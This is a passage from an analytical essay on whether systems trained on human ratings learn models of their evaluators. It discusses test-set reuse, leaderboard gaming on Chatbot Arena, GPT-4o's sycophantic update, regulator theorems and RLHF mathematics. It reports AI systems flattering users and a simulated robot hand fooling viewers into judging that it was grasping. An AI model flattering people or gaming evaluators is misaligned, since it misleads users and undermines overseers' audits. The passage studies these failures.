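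The number of bits also doesn't determine how much difference they make. Suppose one in $10^{15}$ training runs from random weights would, by chance, give a frame model a usable account of what persuades engineers. Over ten rounds, a team can make $8^{10}$ different sequences of choices, or about a billion, so the chance that any of them leads to such a model is at most about one in a million. Choice alone can therefore build very little in a system that starts with no knowledge of people.

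A pretrained language model has already learned from its training text how people flatter and reassure each other. If one of eight versions happens to flatter users more than the others, developers can select it with a single choice, which carries 3 bits of information. Similarly, a few bits specifying a rating category are enough to switch Maia-2 from a strong player's moves to a beginner's blunders.

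A tendency toward symmetry is also easy to select for, even in a model that started from random weights, because some of its frames will be symmetrical by chance. By choosing among versions, engineers can therefore easily fit a model to their taste, which is enough to weaken an audit. Their choices are much less likely to give a system trained only on simulations the knowledge it would need to manipulate anyone.

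### Using the same test twice

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem. Developers normally hold back some data from training and use it as a test set. If they change the system in response to the test result and then test it again on the same data, the system begins to fit the peculiarities of that test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that any analysis chosen in advance has a chance of at most $\beta$ of giving a misleading result on a randomly drawn test set. If the analyst chooses the analysis after learning $k$ bits about that test set, then

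$$P(\text{misleading result})\le 2^k\beta.$$

The proof is short. With $k$ bits, the analyst could have learned at most $2^k$ different things, so at most $2^k$ analyses could come next. The chance that the test set is misleading for at least one of them is at most the sum of their separate chances. The same reasoning gave the one-in-a-million limit on the accidental model of engineers. Bits from successive rounds add up because the number of possible histories is the product of the numbers of possible answers in each round.

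By a standard inequality, a fixed classifier's measured accuracy on a test set of 10,000 examples has less than a 4 in $10^{22}$ chance of being off by more than five percentage points. Even after developers have learned 50 bits of information from the test set, the chance is less than one in two million. After about 71 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer informative.

Dwork and colleagues also ran an experiment far past that point. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labelled them by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that correlated most strongly in training. Learning only whether to keep each of the 10,000 attributes can reveal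 up to 10,000 bits about the test set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set.

The theorem also holds for human reviewers, since the proof uses nothing specific to data. Suppose a company draws a panel of engineers at random from a large pool, and only one possible panel in 1,000 would approve a given frame that will buckle. After the developers have learned five bits about the panel's tastes, the chance that their next bad frame gets through is at most 32 in 1,000. A new panel would bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Rotating reviewers therefore protects against their individual quirks, but it doesn't help when the whole profession has the same blind spot. If nobody in the pool checks for buckling, almost any panel would approve the frame from the start.

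*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone can exploit this kind of leak deliberately. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, lets contestants submit lists of predicted labels and displays their scores on part of the test data. In the attack, a contestant submits many random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With two possible labels and $n$ test examples, $k$ submissions raise the score by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would yield a combined list that scores about 61% on 4,000 hidden labels but 50%, no better than chance, on any others.

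Their remedy, the Ladder, displays a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Few submissions clear the margin, so the contestant learns very little. A design team could do something similar by telling developers only whether a version had passed, but the developers would then lose explanations that help them fix problems. When an engineer explains why a frame will buckle, the developers learn how to fix it, but they also learn what that engineer looks for.

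Ordinary use of a test can be fairly harmless. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. They found little overfitting, and the errors were generally no larger than chance would produce. They suggest that contestants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect using the Ladder. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the outer loop is usually a weak source of pressure.

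### The chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Developers could test unreleased models there under aliases and publish only the one they preferred. At one point LMArena, the organisation behind the site, counted more than 300 such tests and about 400 public models.

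Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard. Choosing one of 27 variants conveys less than 5 bits of information, but the highest of their measured scores is likely to be too high, because a variant can come first partly through luck.

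To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of around 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different candidates from another model's final round. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores overlapped within the margin of error. That is true, but the same random error lets a developer gain by entering twice and publishing the higher score. Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested much larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for them, and Arena objected that the size of the gains depended on an arbitrary choice of variance.

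Both sides were arguing mainly about luck, which affects the score but not the model. Choosing among versions can also pick a model that voters really prefer. Suppose that luck and real appeal each vary among 27 variants with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring variant would lead the mean by about 28 points, half from luck and half from real appeal. Fresh votes would remove the half due to luck and leave the half that depends on what voters like. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the organisers say it is positive if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences".

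Voters respond to style as well as quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, found that the rankings changed once it controlled for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to cover emoji and emotional tone. A developer who picks the variant with the most votes may therefore be selecting for formatting, such as bullet points.

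Meta's public entry from the Llama 4 family showed these traits clearly. It was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one Meta released. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

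Willison also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks, thus choosing among versions separately for each test.

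Zuckerberg's account suggests that most of Meta's gain came from training, since tuning changes the weights. The team could still have learned which tuning the voters preferred by choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they couldn't determine how much of the gain came from training and how much from selection.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also measured the effect of training on leaderboard data without any choice among versions. It compared three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, which differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. On 500 prompts taken from the site, the copy with no such data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model. The copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9%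 with the largest share, so the copies had not become more knowledgeable in general. Arena objected that a language model judged these comparisons, not people, so they don't establish how far a model would rise on the public leaderboard. The results still suggest that training can adapt a model to a particular audience's questions quite quickly.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, text the model receives before the user's message, and on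 Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Training on ratings seems to have produced much of the flattery. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI says users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company is less sure how much each change contributed, and several had looked beneficial when it tested them separately.

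OpenAI chose between versions when it decided whether to release the new one. Automated tests generally looked good, and in a small comparison test, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems. The company relied on the test results and the users' reactions and released the new version, a decision it now calls wrong.

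A decision to release or withhold one model conveys at most 1 bit, so it can't have taught the model how to flatter anyone. The release let through a habit that training had strengthened. But the developers also chose to add the thumbs-up data, and that choice had much larger effects than its 1 bit suggests because it opened another channel. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them clicked a button once a week, the company would collect 500,000 ratings a week, each conveying up to 1 bit. A small bit count for the outer loop can therefore be falsely reassuring, because the developers' choices there also determine how many bits the other channels carry.

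The emergency repair is good evidence that a pretrained model needs little new information to change its manner. OpenAI reports that changing the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, before the company had restored the old version. A system prompt does not change the weights, so the model must already have been able to answer less flatteringly.

The testers' role complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's account, in which rejecting whatever looks odd pushes the process towards outputs that fool reviewers. The testers noticed something odd, and acting on their unease would have kept a worse model from the public. The AI research newsletter Interconnects notes that a company has on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. Human judgment in the outer loop passes on some information about the judges, but it can also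 catch faults that nobody has written a test for.

OpenAI has since promised to give such judgments more weight and to test for sycophancy before each release. The test should be most informative the first time the company uses it. If developers then revise each model until it passes, they will also select for flattery that the test doesn't detect, and they will need new test questions to measure how much remains.

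## Whether pleasing an evaluator requires an inner model of one

Ratings, human-made data and developers' choices can each fit a system to people. Step 4 of the argument is the stronger claim that such a system has a model of its evaluator. A proof that nothing can reliably please an evaluator without modelling it would support that step. Several theorems have roughly this form. They concern agents that control an environment, but they might apply here because an evaluator can be treated as part of the environment.

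### The good regulator theorem

The oldest and most quoted of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a regulator that acts on a system, as a control tower acts on the traffic around an airport. The regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome. They defined regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function $r=h(s)$ of the state $s$.

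To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes causes outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that over all states A occurs 60% of the time and B 40%. If the regulator caused A more often in that state, so that the totals became 70% and 30%, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal. An optimal one causes a single outcome in each state. It might still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state.

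Conant and Ashby call the function $h$ a model of the system, but in a very weak sense of the word. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function could be constant, giving the same action for every state. A program that prints one symmetrical frame for every panel of engineers would then count as a model of the panel. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call those unnecessarily complex. Their proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it never has to infer it.

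Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing counts as good there because it makes that outcome certain. Another reader replies that by "good" Conant and Ashby meant only good at keeping things regular. That seems a fair reading of their paper, but a theorem about regularity has little bearing on whether a system pleases anyone.

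### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is false if "model" means something that reconstructs the system's state from evidence. With some tidying, the original proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate, which it could do without estimating anything.

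The repaired theorem gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some information $X$, stores something $M$ and loses access to $X$. It then receives further information $Y$, which determines the problem it faces, and must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. For the frame model, $X$ could be a client's comments on earlier designs and $Y$ could be the next site. The system $S$ that the model needs information about is the client's taste.

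Wentworth's conditions are that the regulator acts optimally, that information arrives in these two stages, that the regulator stores as little as it can, and that the later problems are varied enough. "Varied enough" means that whenever two sets of comments justify different beliefs about the client's taste, the best frames differ for at least one site. Under these conditions, $M$ corresponds one-to-one with the Bayesian posterior $P(S\mid X)$, the probability of each possible taste given the comments.

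To see why, suppose two sets of comments justify the same beliefs. The best frame for every site is then the same, so a memory that distinguished them would store something useless. If they justify different beliefs, the best frame differs for at least one site, and the regulator can choose the best frame in each case only if its memory differs. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is one best strategy.) This second half of the argument is the part that matters for human models, and it holds even if storage isn't minimal. A network that wasn't trained to save memory may store much else about the comments, but if it acts optimally, it must still keep what they reveal about taste.

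A frame model that receives no comments, by contrast, has no evidence about the client, so the posterior is the same every time and the theorem doesn't require it to store anything in memory. One reader of Wentworth's post proposed treating the training data as $X$ and the network's weights as $M$. Wentworth agreed in outline but thought any particular architecture would need careful setup. Under the reader's proposal, panels whose tastes call for different frames must produce different weights, which is step 3 of the argument.

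### Adapting to changed conditions

The repaired theorem concerns beliefs about a state. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result about causes. In its setup, an agent sees part of its environment and makes one decision. Somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a chosen value, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without retraining. If it chooses optimally after every such change to every variable, and after every random mixture of changes, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its success. The only exceptions are very finely tuned environments.

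The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system must give a reviewer either a brief or a detailed answer. A hurried reviewer approves only brief answers and an unhurried one only detailed answers. The reviewer is normally in a hurry with some probability $p$, which an outside investigator wants to discover. The investigator tells the system that, with probability $q$, someone will impose a deadline that makes the reviewer hurry, and otherwise nothing will change. The advantage of a detailed answer is then

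$$(1-q)(1-2p)-q.$$

An optimal system switches to brief answers when this reaches zero. If it switches at $q=0.2$, then $1-2p=0.25$ and $p$ is 0.375. The investigator learns how often the reviewer hurries from the system's choices alone. The full proof repeats this kind of query for every variable that affects success.

Richens and Everitt also prove a version of their theorem for imperfect agents. If an agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that influence the result. This holds reasonably well when an engineer scores one answer, provided that the answer doesn't change her taste, but not when a user's mood changes over a long conversation.

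The theorem is limited here mainly by the range of changes the agent must handle. Training on one panel's ratings never requires a frame model to cope with a panel that is suddenly rushed or differently briefed, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can't. A system that did adapt to deadlines, tiredness and changes in what reviewers could see would need a great deal of information about how these things affect judgment, and that would be a rich human model.

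### Goals with many steps, and with one

Richens, Abel and colleagues drop the changes to the environment and vary the agent's goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and receives goals that may consist of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. Its chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For $n>1$, anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

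$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In this method, the investigator offers the agent bets. Suppose the environment is a review panel that approves a certain frame with probability 0.3. The agent will submit the frame 50 times, and the investigator lets it choose between two goals, getting at most $k$ approvals or getting more than $k$. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When $k$ is 0, a competent agent chooses "more than $k$", and as $k$ rises it eventually switches. If it switches near 15, the investigator can infer that the panel approves the frame about 30% of the time. Fifty submissions correspond to a goal with 101 subgoals, so with $\delta=0.1$ the error in this estimate is at most 0.07.

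Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method for extracting an agent's model of its environment, using agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals at the shallowest setting, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and much deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. Because these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, the experiment tests whether an outsider can extract a model, not whether an agent could succeed without one.

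Producing a frame that gets a single score is a one-step goal, and the result reverses for such goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals must be met immediately after its first action, even an optimal agent gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every transition probability $P$ from 0 to 1. They conclude that such agents, which they call myopic, do not need to learn a world model.

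It would be easy to read too much into this. Where frames differ in their chances of approval, a myopic agent must still choose the one with the best chance. The ranking it needs is information about the panel, so the agent still fits its evaluator. It can do without any estimate of how likely approval is, or of what the panel will do afterwards. (Standard RLHF reveals somewhat more, even with one step, because the policies before and after training together reveal the gaps between scores.)

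None of these theorems shows that a system needs more than fit to please a fixed panel with single designs. They begin to imply that it needs more when it must handle differences between evaluators, changes in them, or their reactions over several steps.

### Constant and varying evaluators

The optimal policy for RLHF shows where the line falls. Suppose that several raters score the answers to a question, that rater $m$ gives answer $y$ the score $r_m(y)$, and that the system sees some cues $h$ along with the question. If the reward model gives each answer the average score that raters with those cues would give it, the best policy is

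$$\pi^*(y\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_m P(m\mid h)\,r_m(y)\right).$$

If there is only one rater, or all the raters have the same taste, the sum is $r(y)$. The cues then don't affect the score, and training can turn the evaluator's taste into a fixed habit, like the orchid's scent. The same is true if the raters differ but leave no cues, because $P(m\mid h)$ is then each rater's share of the ratings. When the raters have different tastes and the cues help distinguish them, the average score changes with the cues, and the best policy has to change too.

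In a simple example, two raters, Clara and Daniel, each ask half the questions and score the answers they get. Clara likes brief answers and scores them 1, medium ones 0.7 and detailed ones 0. Daniel likes detailed answers and reverses those scores. The starting policy produces all three kinds equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.25. If nothing in a question reveals who asked it, the average scores are 0.5 for brief answers, 0.7 for medium and 0.5 for detailed, so the system learns to prefer medium answers, which are neither rater's favourite.

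If 90% of questions typed on a phone come from Clara, or if she signs her questions, the best policy for her questions changes.

| What the question reveals | Brief | Medium | Detailed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Typed on a phone | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Signed by Clara | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

Developers usually collect comparisons rather than scores, which changes the habit a system learns from unmarked raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which depends on how often each answer would beat the alternatives. Suppose Clara makes 60% of the comparisons and both raters always pick the answer they score higher. Brief answers then beat both alternatives 60% of the time and rank first, although medium answers have the higher average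 score (0.70 against 0.60). The system would learn to give brief answers, which suit the majority, still without needing to work out who is asking.

With cues, it does need something that works like an estimate of who is asking. In the formula for the best policy, the cues affect the scores only through $P(m\mid h)$. A phone and a hasty spelling mistake that point equally strongly to Clara must therefore have the same effect. An outsider can even calculate the estimate from the answers. Since all three kinds of answer start out equally common,

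$$P(\text{Clara}\mid h)=\frac12\left(1+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{brief}\mid h)}{\pi^*(\text{detailed}\mid h)}\right),$$

which gives 0.9 for the questions typed on a phone, before rounding. A network computes its output from its internal activity, so the activity must contain this information as well. An optimal policy for varying, recognisable evaluators therefore implies encoding as well as fit.

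Only an experiment can establish that a single variable holds the estimate and that altering it would change the answers. Karvonen's experiment established both for the chess network, where players varied in skill and their earlier moves indicated how skilled they were.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that face one of several hidden environments and can learn which one only from experience. Suppose two clients send a design assistant the same request but want incompatible answers, and only an earlier exchange reveals which client is asking. To do nearly as well as possible with both, the assistant must have different memories of them when the request arrives.

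The theorem also sets a minimum on how much the memories must differ. Suppose the right answer scores 0.6 higher than the wrong one on the approval scale, and the assistant falls at most 0.06 short of the best possible result with either client. Ignoring any discount for delay, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 1 − 0.06/0.6 − 0.06/0.6, or 0.8. If the two clients were equally likely, someone who saw only the assistant's memory could identify the client at least 90% of the time.

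Yamin and colleagues point out that differences between environments don't matter if the same action works well in all of them. If Clara and Daniel would both be happy with a one-line answer followed by an appendix, the system could learn to give everyone that format. A system needs to distinguish evaluators only if they disagree about what is acceptable.

### Systems that fall short

The most obvious objection is that no real system is optimal. The theorems allow for only limited failure. If the assistant's shortfall in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.06, the minimum distance between its memories would be zero, and it might not distinguish between the clients at all.

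*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the requirement from doing well at every task to doing well on average, and also allows agents that choose partly at random. The proof centers on a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of 0.8, and an agent's success rate is 5% lower than the best possible, the agent can choose the wrong side at most 6.7% of the time. An agent with a good record must therefore distinguish most of the situations that call for different bets. Where tasks come from a mixture of regimes, such as different reviewers, Nayebi shows that success selects for internal states that track the regime. The result covers only distinctions that the tasks test.

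A system can score well on average without distinguishing rare evaluators from the rest. If only 2% of the questions came from Daniel, a system that treated everyone as Clara would average 0.90, against 0.92 for one that always identified who was asking. With so small a difference, training would put little pressure on the system to tell them apart. Yet Williams and Carroll's models learned to identify vulnerable users who made up 2% of the total. The theorems set a minimum for what a successful system must contain, and training may well produce more than that.

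### Tables and trivial models

A harder objection is that a system could meet all these conditions with a lookup table. One row would call for brief answers to questions signed by Clara, and another for detailed answers to questions signed by Daniel. The table would always match the answer to the judge, but few people would say that it models either of them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept something close to this. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself or its environment within some desired set of states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates as new input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain why many simple robots and simulated creatures succeed with no apparent model. They also hold that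 the beliefs depend partly on the observer, and that another observer might attribute different ones, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. On this account, every successful system has a model of its evaluator, but that may tell us very little about the system.

A table of past cases works only when there are few cues. Thirty yes-or-no cues have more than a billion combinations, and a table would need a line for each. If the cues are independent for a given rater, a system that adds up the evidence needs only about one number per cue. It can also handle combinations that never occurred in training, which a table would not contain. Researchers could test whether a system works this way by giving it new combinations of cues that support the same conclusion about the rater and checking whether its answers agree. A table does seem to be enough, though, for a system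 that sees only a signature. Its answers depend on who is asking, but it only needs to know which answers go with Clara's name.

### Whether the model is of a mind

The theorems also don't involve minds, since a rater appears in the equations only as a list of scores. If two programs replaced Clara and Daniel, giving the same scores and leaving the same cues, the optimal policy would be the same. A system's success alone therefore can't show that it represents a person's thoughts.

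Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a related reason for caution. The paper extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and can't see the true state of their environment. Even if every state looks the same, an agent that does well at the test goals must have the right transition probabilities. But after its first choice it can move at random, so it only has to calculate which goal is likelier. And if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world. A system that can observe ratings but not the reasoning behind them can therefore learn to earn high ratings without learning why people give them.

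The theorems don't address whether a system represents minds, but this doesn't affect the audit worry, which requires only fit. It is also less reassuring about manipulation than it sounds, because a system can steer someone by predicting what she will do, without representing her thoughts. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number he liked without knowing what, if anything, the horse was thinking, but he had to know in advance how Hans would react to his movements. A system that submits one frame for one score can manage without such predictions, but one that successfully pursues varied goals through several rounds of review comes much closer to the conditions under which Richens and colleagues prove that it must have them.

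## Whether the model lies in the weights or in the training loop

A system with several recognisable evaluators needs something like an estimate of who is judging it, but for a system with one fixed panel, a habit is enough. In both cases, the people who shaped the system have usually gone by the time anyone uses it. After training, the frame model is a file of numbers that engineers who never met its raters can run. That file may contain a model of the raters, or only the results of a process that responded to them.

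### Three answers

The simplest answer is that the model is in the weights. Anyone can copy a trained network to a computer that has no raters, reward model or training data, and it will behave as before. After training, the raters can influence the system only through its weights. Let $R$ be the raters' tastes, $W$ the weights and $B$ the system's behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with those raters. Then a standard inequality from information theory gives

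$$I(B;R)\le I(W;R),$$

so the behaviour can't carry more information about the raters than the weights do. If a stranger can tell from ten frames whether the raters liked symmetry, that information must be in the weights. Karvonen's work on chess also supports this answer, because he found and altered the skill variable in a finished network.

One could instead place the model in the training loop and treat the weights as the loop's product. The best argument for this comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right gets it 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90%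 of the time, a mouse that learns of the change and switches sides still gets it 70% of the time, while one that keeps heading right gets it only 30% of the time.

A thermostat is like the mouse that keeps heading right. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will go on operating it as before, although designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues think most policies trained by reinforcement learning are similar, so they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. They are writing about agency rather than models of people, but the argument carries over fairly well. If the panel's taste changed, the training loop would start to produce different frames, but the frozen model wouldn't.

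A third possibility is that the model consists in a relation between the weights and the loop, so neither is enough alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reviews philosophical theories of what makes an internal state be about something. Most of them require that the state carry information the system uses, and that it acquired the function of carrying that information through selection or learning. For example, natural selection kept neurons in the primary visual cortex because they respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error because its function is to detect edges. By this standard, a variable in the frame model is about the raters only if it has the right history with them, so identical weights that arose by chance would not be about anyone.

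The mathematics of RLHF gives this view some support. For any final policy $\pi^*$ and any set of scores $r$, there is a starting policy from which training on those scores would lead to that final policy:

$$\pi_0(y)\ \propto\ \pi^*(y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In the earlier example, a panel that liked confidence raised the share of confident answers from 40% to 74%. A panel that scored hesitant answers half a point higher than confident ones would have produced the same final policy if the system had started out confident 96% of the time. The inequality still holds, but no one can identify the panel from the final policy without some knowledge of where training began.

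*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that RLHF gives a language model the function of producing true statements, because raters score answers partly for truthfulness. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Where false answers look true, as in the tasks that Wen and colleagues used, training favours whatever raters approve. The model's internal states then seem more likely to be about the raters' beliefs than about the facts.

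### Four tests

Part of this disagreement is about what "model" means, which no experiment will settle. But the three answers also suggest different expectations about a finished system.

| Test | Model in the weights | Model in the loop | Model in the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights and remove the evaluator | The system keeps its model, and may act differently if it can tell that nobody is judging | A habit remains, but nothing tracks the evaluator | A habit remains, and its history still ties it to the old evaluator |
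| Swap in an evaluator with other tastes | The system adjusts if it has cues to the new tastes | Nothing changes without retraining | The system carries on and is now wrong about its evaluator |
| Probe and intervene | Some variable stands for the evaluator, and changing it changes the behaviour | Only variables about the task turn up | A variable may turn up, but only its history shows whom it is about |
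| Move the system to people it never met | It responds to their own traits | It treats them like the old evaluators | It succeeds where cues mean what they meant in training |

Anyone who runs the swap test has to specify whether the system may retrain. Clara liked brief answers, and Daniel liked detailed ones. A system trained only on Clara's scores averages 0.92 from her. If Daniel replaces her and the weights stay frozen, the average falls to 0.17. If the developers retrain from the same starting policy on Daniel's scores, it returns to 0.92. A system trained on signed questions from both of them averages 0.92 from each without retraining. As long as Clara is the only judge, nobody can distinguish this system from the one trained for her alone.

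### The robot hand

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

This system's domain was restricted to a simulated arm and some objects, and under the training method, the only information about the viewers that affected its weights came from their choices between clips. The trick could have developed in small steps. A robot that moves more or less at random will sometimes have its hand in front of the object. On a flat screen this looks like the start of a grasp, so viewers prefer that clip. Training then makes similar poses more common, and viewers choose the most convincing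 of those. Nothing in the robot has to represent a viewer at any point in this process.

OpenAI reported only the trick and a remedy, so most of the tests remain thought experiments. If the weights were frozen and the room were empty, the hand would presumably still take up its pose, because it had no way to detect an audience. If the camera never moved, the policy also had no need to represent the camera's position, and a probe would probably find only joint angles and the object's location. A new viewer standing to one side would see the hand hovering in front of the object.

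The remedy is close to a swap test with retraining. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth more easily, and reports that this addressed the problem. The lines changed what the evaluators could see and therefore what they chose, and training on those choices changed the weights, whereas nothing would have led a frozen policy to stop the behavior.

The loop answer fits this case best. The relation answer also accounts for the pose being deceptive from only one angle. Someone who examined the weights without knowing the camera's position could not tell that the pose was a trick. An audit could no longer use people's approval as evidence that the robot had grasped anything. But the hand could not have adjusted its pose to fool someone watching from another angle.

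### The reward model as a separate store

These robots were trained with an early form of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used separate neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and trained the reward model on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. DeepMind (2017) calls the reward model the "reward predictor".

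Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in the same period, so nearly all of its scores came from the reward predictor, which clearly counts as a human model.

Some of that information came from the developers rather than from training. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever they are comparing. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two clips' total scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the better clip is

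$$P=0.9\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}+0.05,$$

which never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. The system also sought out information about people. It trained several reward predictors and asked for human judgments on the pairs of clips about which they disagreed most.

This human model is a separate file in the training loop. Once training ends, the robot needs only the policy, which can do without much of what the reward predictor contains because it only has to avoid bad backflips, while the predictor has to score them as well as good ones. However, a product that uses best-of-N selection keeps its reward model after release. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward network, and the raters' scores exist only as a comparison between the policies before and after training, as we would expect from the relation answer.

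Even an explicit model of raters can go out of date. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, with a program that used the game's real score standing in for the human judges. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had not trained the reward predictor to judge such play. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. This is evidence that the model lies in the training loop, because the predictor stayed accurate only while the loop kept correcting it.

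Researchers trained policies for the racing game Enduro on feedback from two groups with different preferences. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy trained on their choices learned to pass them. For another run, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and preferred clips in which the car kept level with the others. After about 1,300 comparisons, that policy stayed almost exactly level for much of the time. The same training loop produced both styles, but nothing suggests that either finished policy could have switched to the other style without retraining.

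### What feedback leaves in the network

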